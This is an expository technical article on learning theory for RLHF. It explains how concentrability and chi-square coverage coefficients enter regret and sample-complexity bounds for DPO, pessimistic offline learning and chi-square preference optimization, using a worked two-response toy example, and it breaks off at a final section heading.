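# Coverability and concentrability coefficients in regret bounds for online preference learning

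## Learning from pairwise comparisons online, and what regret measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Collecting comparisons takes money and time, so theorists prove upper bounds on how many an algorithm needs before the model comes close to the best it could be. Most of these bounds contain a coefficient for how well the comparisons cover the answers that matter. Concentrability and coverability are two such coefficients. In online preference learning, the algorithm gathers comparisons during training, on answers from the model it is training.

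### Prompts, responses and a hidden reward

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response. A policy $\pi$, such as a language model, gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Most of the theory treats a whole response as a single action, which makes RLHF a contextual bandit problem. In such a problem, the learner sees a context, picks an action, and gets feedback only on that action. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) instead models the response one token at a time, with the prompt and the tokens so far as the state. The probability of a response is then the product of its token probabilities, and the definitions below carry over unchanged.

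The labels need a model too. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have a reward gap of 0, each is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 5, more than 99%. Comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward, but finding the best policy does not require it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. Theorists also assume that rewards lie between 0 and some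 $R_{\max}$, and several papers set $R_{\max}=1$.

The Bradley–Terry model rules out people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also analyses a general preference model with no hidden reward, where the objective becomes a game between two policies.

### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations. The objective rewards high-scoring responses and charges for moving away from that starting point:

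$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta>0$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Many papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers and keeps it near the responses on which the fitted reward is accurate.

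This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,\exp\big(r(y')/\beta\big).$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Put that into the objective, and the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

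$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer and $\beta\log Z$ is the best attainable value. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) states the same optimum and value in the lemma that begins its analysis. The formula also shows that a policy's value falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

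Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ and picks the policy that makes the observed labels most likely. The older procedure first fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it, whereas DPO solves a single classification problem.

### One prompt, two responses

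A toy case helps to check the definitions. It has one prompt and two possible responses, an ordinary one, A, and a better one, B. The reference policy almost always produces A, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)=0.001$. The rewards are $r(A)=0$ and $r(B)=1$, and $\beta\approx 0.11$.

The closed form gives the odds of B against A under the optimal policy as $\frac{0.001}{0.999}\cdot e^{1/0.11}$, or about 9 to 1. So $\pi^*$ puts a probability of about 0.9 on B, a response the reference policy produces once in 1,000 draws on average. The value of $\pi^*$ is about 0.25, which is its expected reward of 0.90 minus a penalty of 0.65. The value of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 0.001.

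This result depends mostly on the choice of $\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy would put only 0.27% on B, so there would be almost nothing to discover. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small $\beta$ because it lets a model move well away from its starting point and produce new behaviour. When $\beta$ is small enough, a guarantee about $J_\beta$ also serves as a guarantee about plain expected reward.

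### The offline and online protocols

In the offline protocol, the learner fits a policy to a fixed dataset and collects no more data. To build the dataset, someone samples two responses per prompt from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and an annotator labels each pair. In practice, developers like to reuse public comparison data, whose responses came from some other model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest in that case first training $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between it and the model that generated the data.

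In the online protocol, learning runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$:

1. A prompt arrives, and the learner samples two responses, at least one of them from its current policy $\pi_t$.
2. An annotator labels the pair.
3. The learner adds the pair to its data and computes $\pi_{t+1}$ from everything gathered so far.

Algorithms differ in where the second response comes from. Online DPO, which reruns DPO on the growing dataset, draws both responses from $\pi_t$. The algorithms of Xie et al. and Wu et al. draw one from $\pi_t$ and the other from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every comparison is against the same fixed policy.

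In the toy case, each pair the offline learner gets from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ contains both A and B with probability about 0.002. Nearly all the other pairs compare A with itself, so their labels are coin flips. Suppose the learner only has to identify the better response. Since B beats A 73% of the time, a majority vote over 11 A–B comparisons is right about 95% of the time. Getting those 11 comparisons from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ takes about 5,500 labelled pairs on average, whereas a learner that could choose its pairs would need only 11.

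### Regret, sample complexity and the road between them

Regret adds up how far each round's policy fell short of the optimum:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi_t)\big).$$

Regret equals $\beta$ times the summed KL divergence of the policies from $\pi^*$, by the identity above. In the toy case, a learner that always uses $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ adds about 0.25 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. A learner that always answers B adds about 0.012 per round, because the objective penalizes it for being more certain than $\pi^*$. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, for example like $\sqrt{T}$ or $\log T$.

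Each round produces two responses, but Wu and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, count only the regret of the policy that generated the first. A second response drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ therefore adds nothing to the regret. If it counted, it would add a constant amount every round unless $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ were already optimal, and logarithmic regret would be impossible for that sampling scheme. Regret in these papers thus measures how good the learned policies are, and is a poor measure of what users would experience if they saw both responses.

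Sample complexity asks for less. It is the number of comparisons after which the learner can hand over one policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, however bad the earlier ones were. A regret bound gives a sample complexity bound almost for free, because the best of the $T$ policies is at least as good as their average:

$$\min_{t\le T}\big(J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi_t)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

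The learner still has to find the best of the $T$ policies. Xie and colleagues do so with validation data. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid the search by returning the uniform mixture, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random and answers with it. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ then gives the sample complexity. Regret of $c\sqrt{T}$ gives $c^2/\varepsilon^2$, and regret of $c\log T$ gives $c/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 times as large as $1/\varepsilon$, which is why so much recent work focuses on logarithmic regret.

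The conversion adds no error term only because regret here is defined with expected values. *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024) proves a version for ordinary contextual bandits in which regret is computed from the contexts and actions that actually occurred. That version has an extra error term of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ to account for their randomness, which would dominate the $\log(T)/T$ term from a logarithmic regret bound.

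Converting a sample complexity guarantee into a regret guarantee gives a weaker rate. An algorithm with sample complexity $1/\varepsilon^2$ can explore for that many rounds, then commit to what it found for the rest. Its regret is at most of order $1/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon T$. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, this bound is of order $T^{2/3}$, which is worse than $\sqrt{T}$.

### Why the size of the policy class appears in every bound

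The learner picks its policy from a class $\Pi$, for instance all settings of one network's weights. Bounds on the number of comparisons contain either $\log|\Pi|$ or the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The two play the same role because the closed form converts between reward functions and policies, up to a constant per prompt. The analyses also assume realizability, meaning that the policy class contains $\pi^*$ or the reward class contains the true reward.

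The logarithm comes from having to rule out many wrong candidates at once. Take one wrong candidate, and let $h^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the label probabilities it predicts and the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. The chance that $n$ independent comparisons fit this candidate at least as well as they fit the truth is at most $e^{-nh^2/2}$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that any candidate at distance $h$ or more does so is at most $|\Pi|\,e^{-nh^2/2}$. Keeping that below a failure probability $\delta$ requires

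$$h^2 \ge \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

So with probability $1-\delta$ the best-fitting candidate is closer to the truth than this. Doubling the number of candidates adds only a constant to the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. More generally, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that maximum likelihood over a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ has error of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$, and they describe $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ as a measure of the capacity of the class.

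Online data are not independent, because earlier labels determine which responses the learner samples next. The argument still holds with a different concentration inequality and a union bound over rounds. Zhao and colleagues, who assume noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, show that the fitted reward's total squared error on all past data stays below $8\log(NT/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of candidate rewards and $T$ is the number of rounds. This bound grows only logarithmically with $T$, so the average squared error on past data after $t$ rounds shrinks like $1/t$.

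A better proof apparently cannot remove the term in general. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists a lower bound on sample complexity of order $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$, from earlier work by Zhao and others.

The $\log|\Pi|$ term in a bound stands for how much data ordinary supervised learning would need, and the interesting part of the bound is what multiplies it. The term's numerical value is a poor forecast of how many labels are needed in practice. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ settings, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 11 billion, far more labels than anyone could plausibly collect. Theorists use finite classes to keep proofs short. When they need infinite classes, they replace the count with a covering number, the number of meaningfully different candidates.

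### Fitting on one distribution, using on another

The guarantee just derived covers pairs like those in the data. The learner needs something else. Suppose it fits a reward $\hat r$ and computes $\hat\pi$, the optimal policy for $\hat r$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ when $\hat r$ is the judge, and since the KL penalties do not depend on the reward, a few lines of algebra give

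$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[r(y) - \hat r(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\hat r(y) - r(y)\big].$$

Both errors on the right are averages over responses that may be rare in the data. The first is large if the learner underrates the best policy's responses, and the second is large if it overrates its own policy's responses. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem because future examples come from the same distribution as the training set, and Foster and Rakhlin point out that plain fitting is already close to optimal there. Preference learning is meant to change the distribution of responses, so it cannot rely on future responses matching the training data.

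In the toy case, a learner might wrongly estimate a reward gap of 0 between A and B. Its mean squared error in predicting the gap is then 0.002 on pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which looks like an excellent fit, but 0.90 on pairs with one response from $\pi^*$ and one from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The learner's policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ itself, which misses essentially all of the available gain of 0.25.

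Collecting data online helps with one of the two errors. If the learner overrates a response, its policies keep producing that response, and the labels it collects will expose the mistake. But the learner cannot sample from $\pi^*$, because it doesn't know $\pi^*$. Any proof that the learner succeeds therefore has to bound the error on responses it has rarely or never seen by some factor times the error on responses it has seen. The coefficients in these bounds are different choices of that factor, and the simplest compare how often two policies produce the same response.

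## Coverage by the reference policy: worst-case and chi-square density ratios

In the offline protocol, every label concerns responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ produced. How much we can learn from these labels about another policy $\pi$ depends on the density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is how many times as often $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. If the ratio is 900, an error in the estimated reward of $y$ counts 900 times as much in the value of $\pi$ as it does in the data. Theorists summarize these ratios in one number by taking their maximum or their average.

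### The largest ratio

L-infinity concentrability takes the largest. It has a single-policy form and an all-policy form:

$$C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi) = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\Pi) = \sup_{\pi\in\Pi} C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi).$$

In the single-policy form, $\pi$ is usually the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Now let $g(y)$ be any error, for instance the difference between a fitted reward and the true one. For a single prompt,

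$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g^2] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,g(y)^2 \;\le\; C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g^2],$$

and averaging over prompts leaves the inequality intact. No smaller factor works for every $g$, because an error confined to the response with the largest ratio makes the two sides equal.

In the toy case, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives B a probability of 0.001 and $\pi^*$ gives it 0.9, so $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi^*)=900$. A policy that gives B a probability of 0.1 has a coefficient of 100. If $\Pi$ also contains the policy that always answers B, the all-policy coefficient is 1,000.

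The all-policy form quickly becomes very large for language models. If each token in a 100-token response has probability one half under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the whole response has probability about $10^{-30}$. A class containing a policy that always gives this response therefore has a coefficient of at least $10^{30}$.

Proofs still need the all-policy form whenever they assume nothing about the policy that training will return. Coverage of $\pi^*$ is enough to limit how far the learner underrates the best responses. But the data must also cover the learner's own policy $\hat\pi$, which could be any policy in $\Pi$, to limit how far the learner overrates that policy's responses.

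### Averaging the ratio under the policy

Chi-square coverage replaces the maximum by an average, taken under the policy itself:

$$C_{\chi^2}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the chi-square divergence, $\sum_y (\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ averaged over prompts. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call the same coefficient $L_1$ concentrability in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They write it as one plus twice the divergence because their definition of the divergence includes a factor of one half.

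An average cannot exceed a maximum, so $C_{\chi^2}(\pi)\le C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi)$ for every policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows what the coefficient controls. Split $\pi$ into $\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\cdot\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, and then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\big| = \left|\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}}\cdot\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,g(y)\right| \le \sqrt{C_{\chi^2}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g^2]}.$$

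The values for three policies in the toy case are:

| Policy | Probability of B | Largest ratio | Chi-square coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid policy | 0.1 | 100 | about 10.8 |
| Optimal policy | 0.9 | 900 | about 810 |
| Always B | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The average ratio is a ninth of the maximum for the timid policy but almost equal to it for $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ puts nearly all its probability on the response with the extreme ratio. In general, a response with probability $p$ under $\pi$ contributes $p$ times its ratio to the average. Chi-square coverage is therefore much smaller than worst-case coverage when the extreme ratios belong to responses that are rare even under $\pi$.

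Chi-square coverage also helps when the largest density ratios occur on rare prompts. Suppose only one prompt in 100 looks like the toy case, and on the other 99 the optimal policy equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The largest ratio is still 900, but chi-square coverage drops to about 9.

Suppose a learner misjudges the reward of B by 1 and gets A right. The mean squared error under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is then 0.001. Under the timid policy, the average error is 0.1, and the chi-square bound of $\sqrt{10.8\times 0.001}\approx 0.104$ is nearly exact. The largest ratio gives the looser bound $\sqrt{100\times 0.001}\approx 0.32$. But chi-square coverage does not bound the mean *squared* error under the timid policy, which is also 0.1. This is 100 times its value under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, not 10.8 times. A proof that uses squared errors under the new policy therefore cannot simply replace the largest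 ratio with the chi-square coefficient.

### Labels compare two responses

So far, $g$ has been an error on single responses, but RLHF labels compare pairs of responses. The error of a fitted reward is $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$, and the error in the predicted reward gap is $\Delta(y,y')=e(y)-e(y')$. Only gaps affect the labels, so fitting controls the average of $\Delta^2$ over pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

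If a proof evaluates $\Delta$ on pairs with one response from $\pi$ and the other from $\pi'$, the density ratios multiply:

$$\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

For two draws from $\pi^*$ in the toy case, the ratio of the pair (B, B) is $900^2=810{,}000$. The bound doesn't need to include this ratio, since the predicted gap between B and itself is always right.

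The way out is to keep one response of every pair on a fixed baseline. The performance gap of a learner contains the errors of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, and one can measure both against $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r-\hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta].$$

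The baseline terms cancel, so the identity is exact. In each average on the right, the factor for $y'$ is 1 and only one ratio remains. With chi-square coverage the bound can even be a little sharper than before. The average of $\Delta^2$ over reference pairs is twice the variance of $e$ under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so applying Cauchy–Schwarz to $\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta]\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\big(C_{\chi^2}(\pi)-1\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref},\mathrm{ref}}[\Delta^2]}.$$

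For the learner that does not distinguish A from B, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 809\cdot 0.002}\approx 0.90$, which exactly equals the average error on pairs of $\pi^*$ against $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Huang and colleagues prove the same inequality up to constants and use it to prove their main theorem.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) omits the baseline and bounds the loss of DPO on pairs with one response from $\pi^*$ and one from the DPO policy. The bound has a factor of $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\Pi)^2$ under the square root, so the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the coefficient. Using $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the baseline in the same argument reduces this factor to $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\Pi)$. In the toy case, the bound then requires 1,000 times fewer comparisons for the same algorithm.

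Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use an example to show that whether coverage is finite can depend on the baseline subtracted from the features. Rewards are linear in known features, and two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparisons between them reveal only the weight on the second feature, so the absolute reward of either response has unbounded uncertainty. Subtracting the features of one response from both removes the unidentifiable part and leaves a coefficient of at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

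All of this assumes a hidden reward. When preferences can be circular, the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ no longer depends only on the difference between two scores, and a baseline cannot replace the opponent. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ covers a solution with a maximum density ratio of at most 2, yet every algorithm stays a constant distance from a solution on at least one of them, however many comparisons it gets. The data must also cover the responses that would show that a policy is weak. One sufficient condition bounds the product of an arbitrary policy's density ratio and the solution's.

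### What the KL penalty guarantees by itself

So far the ratios have been whatever the policies happen to be. The closed form of the KL-regularized optimum limits them without any knowledge of the data. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the normalizer $Z$ is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, hence

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \;\le\; \frac{e^{R_{\max}/\beta}}{1} = e^{R_{\max}/\beta}.$$

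The same two steps work for the optimum of any other reward in that range. If $\Pi$ consists of such optima, as it usually does when built from a class of bounded rewards, then $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ also bounds the all-policy coefficient.

This bound is useful when the penalty is strong but nearly uninformative when the penalty is weak, which is the case that most needs explaining. At $\beta=R_{\max}$, no ratio exceeds 2.72. At the toy value of $\beta\approx0.11$, the bound is about 9,000, although the actual ratio is 900 and no policy can exceed 1,000. Halving $\beta$ squares the bound, to about 80 million, while the ratio for B still cannot exceed 1,000.

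A trained model's KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which practitioners routinely track, is a poor guide to the density ratios because it averages their logarithms. The policy that always answers B has a ratio of 1000 on that response, but its KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is only $\log 1000\approx 6.9$. Song and colleagues show that, in general, when the KL divergence is $\kappa$, the ratio on a response with probability $p$ under the trained model can be of order $e^{\kappa/p}$.

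### Pessimism and the first offline guarantees

The first general results on offline RLHF aimed to remove the all-policy coefficient. A learner that maximizes its fitted reward will choose responses it has barely seen if their estimated rewards happen to be high. Zhu and colleagues describe a four-response problem in which the greedy policy for the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, for every sample size above 1.

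Their remedy, standard in offline reinforcement learning, is pessimism. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the data about as well as the best one. It rates each policy by its advantage over the baseline under the least favourable of these rewards, then picks the policy with the highest rating. The argument for why this works takes three steps:

1. The true reward is among those kept, so the true advantage of $\hat\pi$ is at least its pessimistic rating.
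2. The learner preferred $\hat\pi$ to $\pi^*$, so the rating of $\hat\pi$ is at least that of $\pi^*$.
3. The rating of $\pi^*$ falls short of its true advantage by an error averaged over pairs of $\pi^*$ against the baseline.

The bound does not depend on how well the reference policy covers the learned policy $\hat\pi$. If one reward function overestimates the value of a rare response, another in the set of reward functions the learner has kept assigns that response a low value, and the learner uses the lower value.

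For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions, Zhu and colleagues prove that this policy's expected reward is within

$$\text{const}\cdot\Lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Lambda = \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi]-v\big)\big\|,$$

of the optimum, leaving out a factor exponential in the reward range. Here $\phi$ is the feature vector of a response, $v$ the baseline vector, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the feature differences in the compared pairs. $\Lambda$ is large if the typical features of $\pi^*$ point in a direction in which the compared responses hardly differed. A lower bound of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ shows that no algorithm can do better in general by more than a constant.

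$\Lambda$ is a form of chi-square coverage. If each response has its own feature, the pairs are drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $v$ is the average feature vector of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then $\Lambda^2$ equals $\tfrac12(C_{\chi^2}(\pi^*)-1)$, the factor in the pair inequality above. When there are fewer features than responses, $\Lambda$ can be far smaller, because labels on one response then provide information about others.

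Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee from linear rewards to an arbitrary class. They let the class itself determine the coefficient. For each candidate reward they divide its average error on pairs of the target policy against the baseline by its root-mean-square error on the data, and take the largest quotient over the class. With a suitable baseline, the square of this coefficient is at most $C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ of the target policy, and it reaches that value if the class contains every possible reward function. The number of comparisons needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is of order

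$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi^*)\,\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

in that worst case, again leaving out a factor for the flatness of the sigmoid, with $N$ measuring the size of the reward class. They match the dependence on $C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ and on $\varepsilon$ with a lower bound. If the data come only from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and nothing ties the reward of one response to that of another, somebody has to pay for the 900.

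A density ratio ignores such ties between responses, so it can badly overstate the difficulty. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are linear in two features. The data never contain the best response, yet DPO can learn to favour it because comparisons between the other two reveal the relevant weights. Real networks also generalize in some similar way, but nobody knows how to compute a coefficient that accounts for this in a network of practical size.

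Zhan and colleagues also prove that a small per-step coefficient does not suffice for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, although per-step ratios can be used in ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward at every step. They give problems with $H$ steps in which the per-step coefficient is $C$ and the whole-trajectory coefficient is $C^H$. The distinction matters for robots or games, where many different paths lead to the same state. In a language model, the state is the entire text so far, so the state at the last token contains the whole response and the two coefficients coincide. A response's ratio is still the product of its token-level ratios, so a policy that makes every token of a particular 100-token response 10% more likely makes the response about 14,000 times more likely.

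Pessimism in this form is not a practical algorithm, because finding the policy with the best worst-case rating over a set of neural networks is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest turning the constraint into a penalty. Two years later, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still named sufficient conservatism as a primary challenge of the offline problem. Zhu and colleagues had proposed a simpler view, that the penalty keeping a model near its starting point already serves as a kind of pessimism, but Huang and colleagues disagree.

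### A chi-square penalty in place of KL

The case against KL follows from its logarithm. To be pessimistic, a penalty has to grow at least as fast as the possible error in a policy's estimated value, and that error grows like $\sqrt{C_{\chi^2}(\pi)}$. Moving from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the policy that always answers B multiplies chi-square coverage by 1,000 but costs only 6.9 units of KL divergence. With a penalty of $\beta$ times chi-square coverage, by contrast, the error from overrating $\hat\pi$ is under control whatever $\hat\pi$ turns out to be. Let $\epsilon_n^2$ be the mean squared error on reference pairs. Then

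$$\sqrt{C_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi)\,\epsilon_n^2} \;-\; \beta\, C_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_n^2}{4\beta},$$

because $\sqrt{ab}\le \beta a + b/(4\beta)$ for any nonnegative $a$ and $b$. The coverage of the learned policy has cancelled.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a method they call chi-square preference optimization ($\chi$PO), which is DPO with a different link function. $\chi$PO replaces DPO's reward $\beta\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\beta(z+\log z)$, clips the resulting reward gaps to a fixed range, and otherwise solves the same classification problem. The term $z$ comes from the chi-square penalty and $\log z$ from an added KL penalty. A pure chi-square penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula linking reward and policy no longer holds, and the KL term prevents that.

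The main theorem compares the expected reward $J$ of the learned policy with that of any other policy $\pi$. Apart from factors that depend on the reward range,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C_{\chi^2}(\pi)\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \beta\, C_{\chi^2}(\pi) + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\beta n}.$$

The middle term is the bias from penalizing $\pi$ itself, and the last term is the remaining error from overestimating $\hat\pi$. Choosing $\beta$ to balance them makes both as small as the first term, so about $C_{\chi^2}(\pi)\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$. This is a single-policy guarantee for an implementable algorithm. However, the right $\beta$ depends on the coverage of $\pi$, which is unknown. If $\beta$ is chosen without knowing it, the bound grows linearly with $C_{\chi^2}(\pi)$ instead of with its square root.

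The guarantee is for plain expected reward and holds against every comparison policy. In the toy case, the number of comparisons needed is on the order of $10.8\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ to compete with the timid policy and $810\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ to compete with $\pi^*$. So the chi-square penalty does not reduce the number of comparisons needed to discover B. It also keeps the learner near the reference policy until the data support moving away. Huang and colleagues show that the optimum under their penalty has ratios of at most about $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, rather than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.11$, this limits B's probability to about 1%, and raising it to 90% would require lowering $\beta$ to roughly 0.0011.

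An example from Huang and colleagues, worked here with $n=100$ comparisons, shows the difference between the two penalties. The reference policy gives a safe response half of the time, two rare responses 0.5% of the time each, and a worthless one otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner must find out which. With a probability of about 13%, neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then choose the wrong one. If it does, and $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularized policy puts about 60% of its probability on the rare response with reward 0 and earns 0.20, much less than the 0.5 from always giving the safe response. The chi-square version puts 3% there and 93% on the safe response, and earns 0.47. Even with the best $\beta$, near 0.22, the KL version still falls about 0.08 short of 0.5. Huang and colleagues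 prove that with more data, the smallest shortfall achievable by tuning $\beta$ shrinks exponentially more slowly for DPO than for $\chi$PO.

The same example reproduces a known oddity of DPO, that training can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularized policy lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 40% and that of the worthless common response to almost zero. Every response in the data loses probability to a response that is not in the data.

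Huang and colleagues tested $\chi$PO on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge. With a weak penalty of $\beta=0.005$ and four passes over the data, $\chi$PO won 51.6% of comparisons against a baseline, while DPO won 0.5%. This gap somewhat overstates $\chi$PO's advantage, because the same $\beta$ keeps a $\chi$PO model much closer to its starting point. At each method's best setting, the win rates were 56.5% for $\chi$PO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference well within the noise of three runs. The experiment supports the claim that $\chi$PO is robust to a badly chosen $\beta$ and to overtraining, but it offers little evidence that $\chi$PO performs better than DPO when both are well tuned.

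### Does DPO need broader coverage than RLHF?

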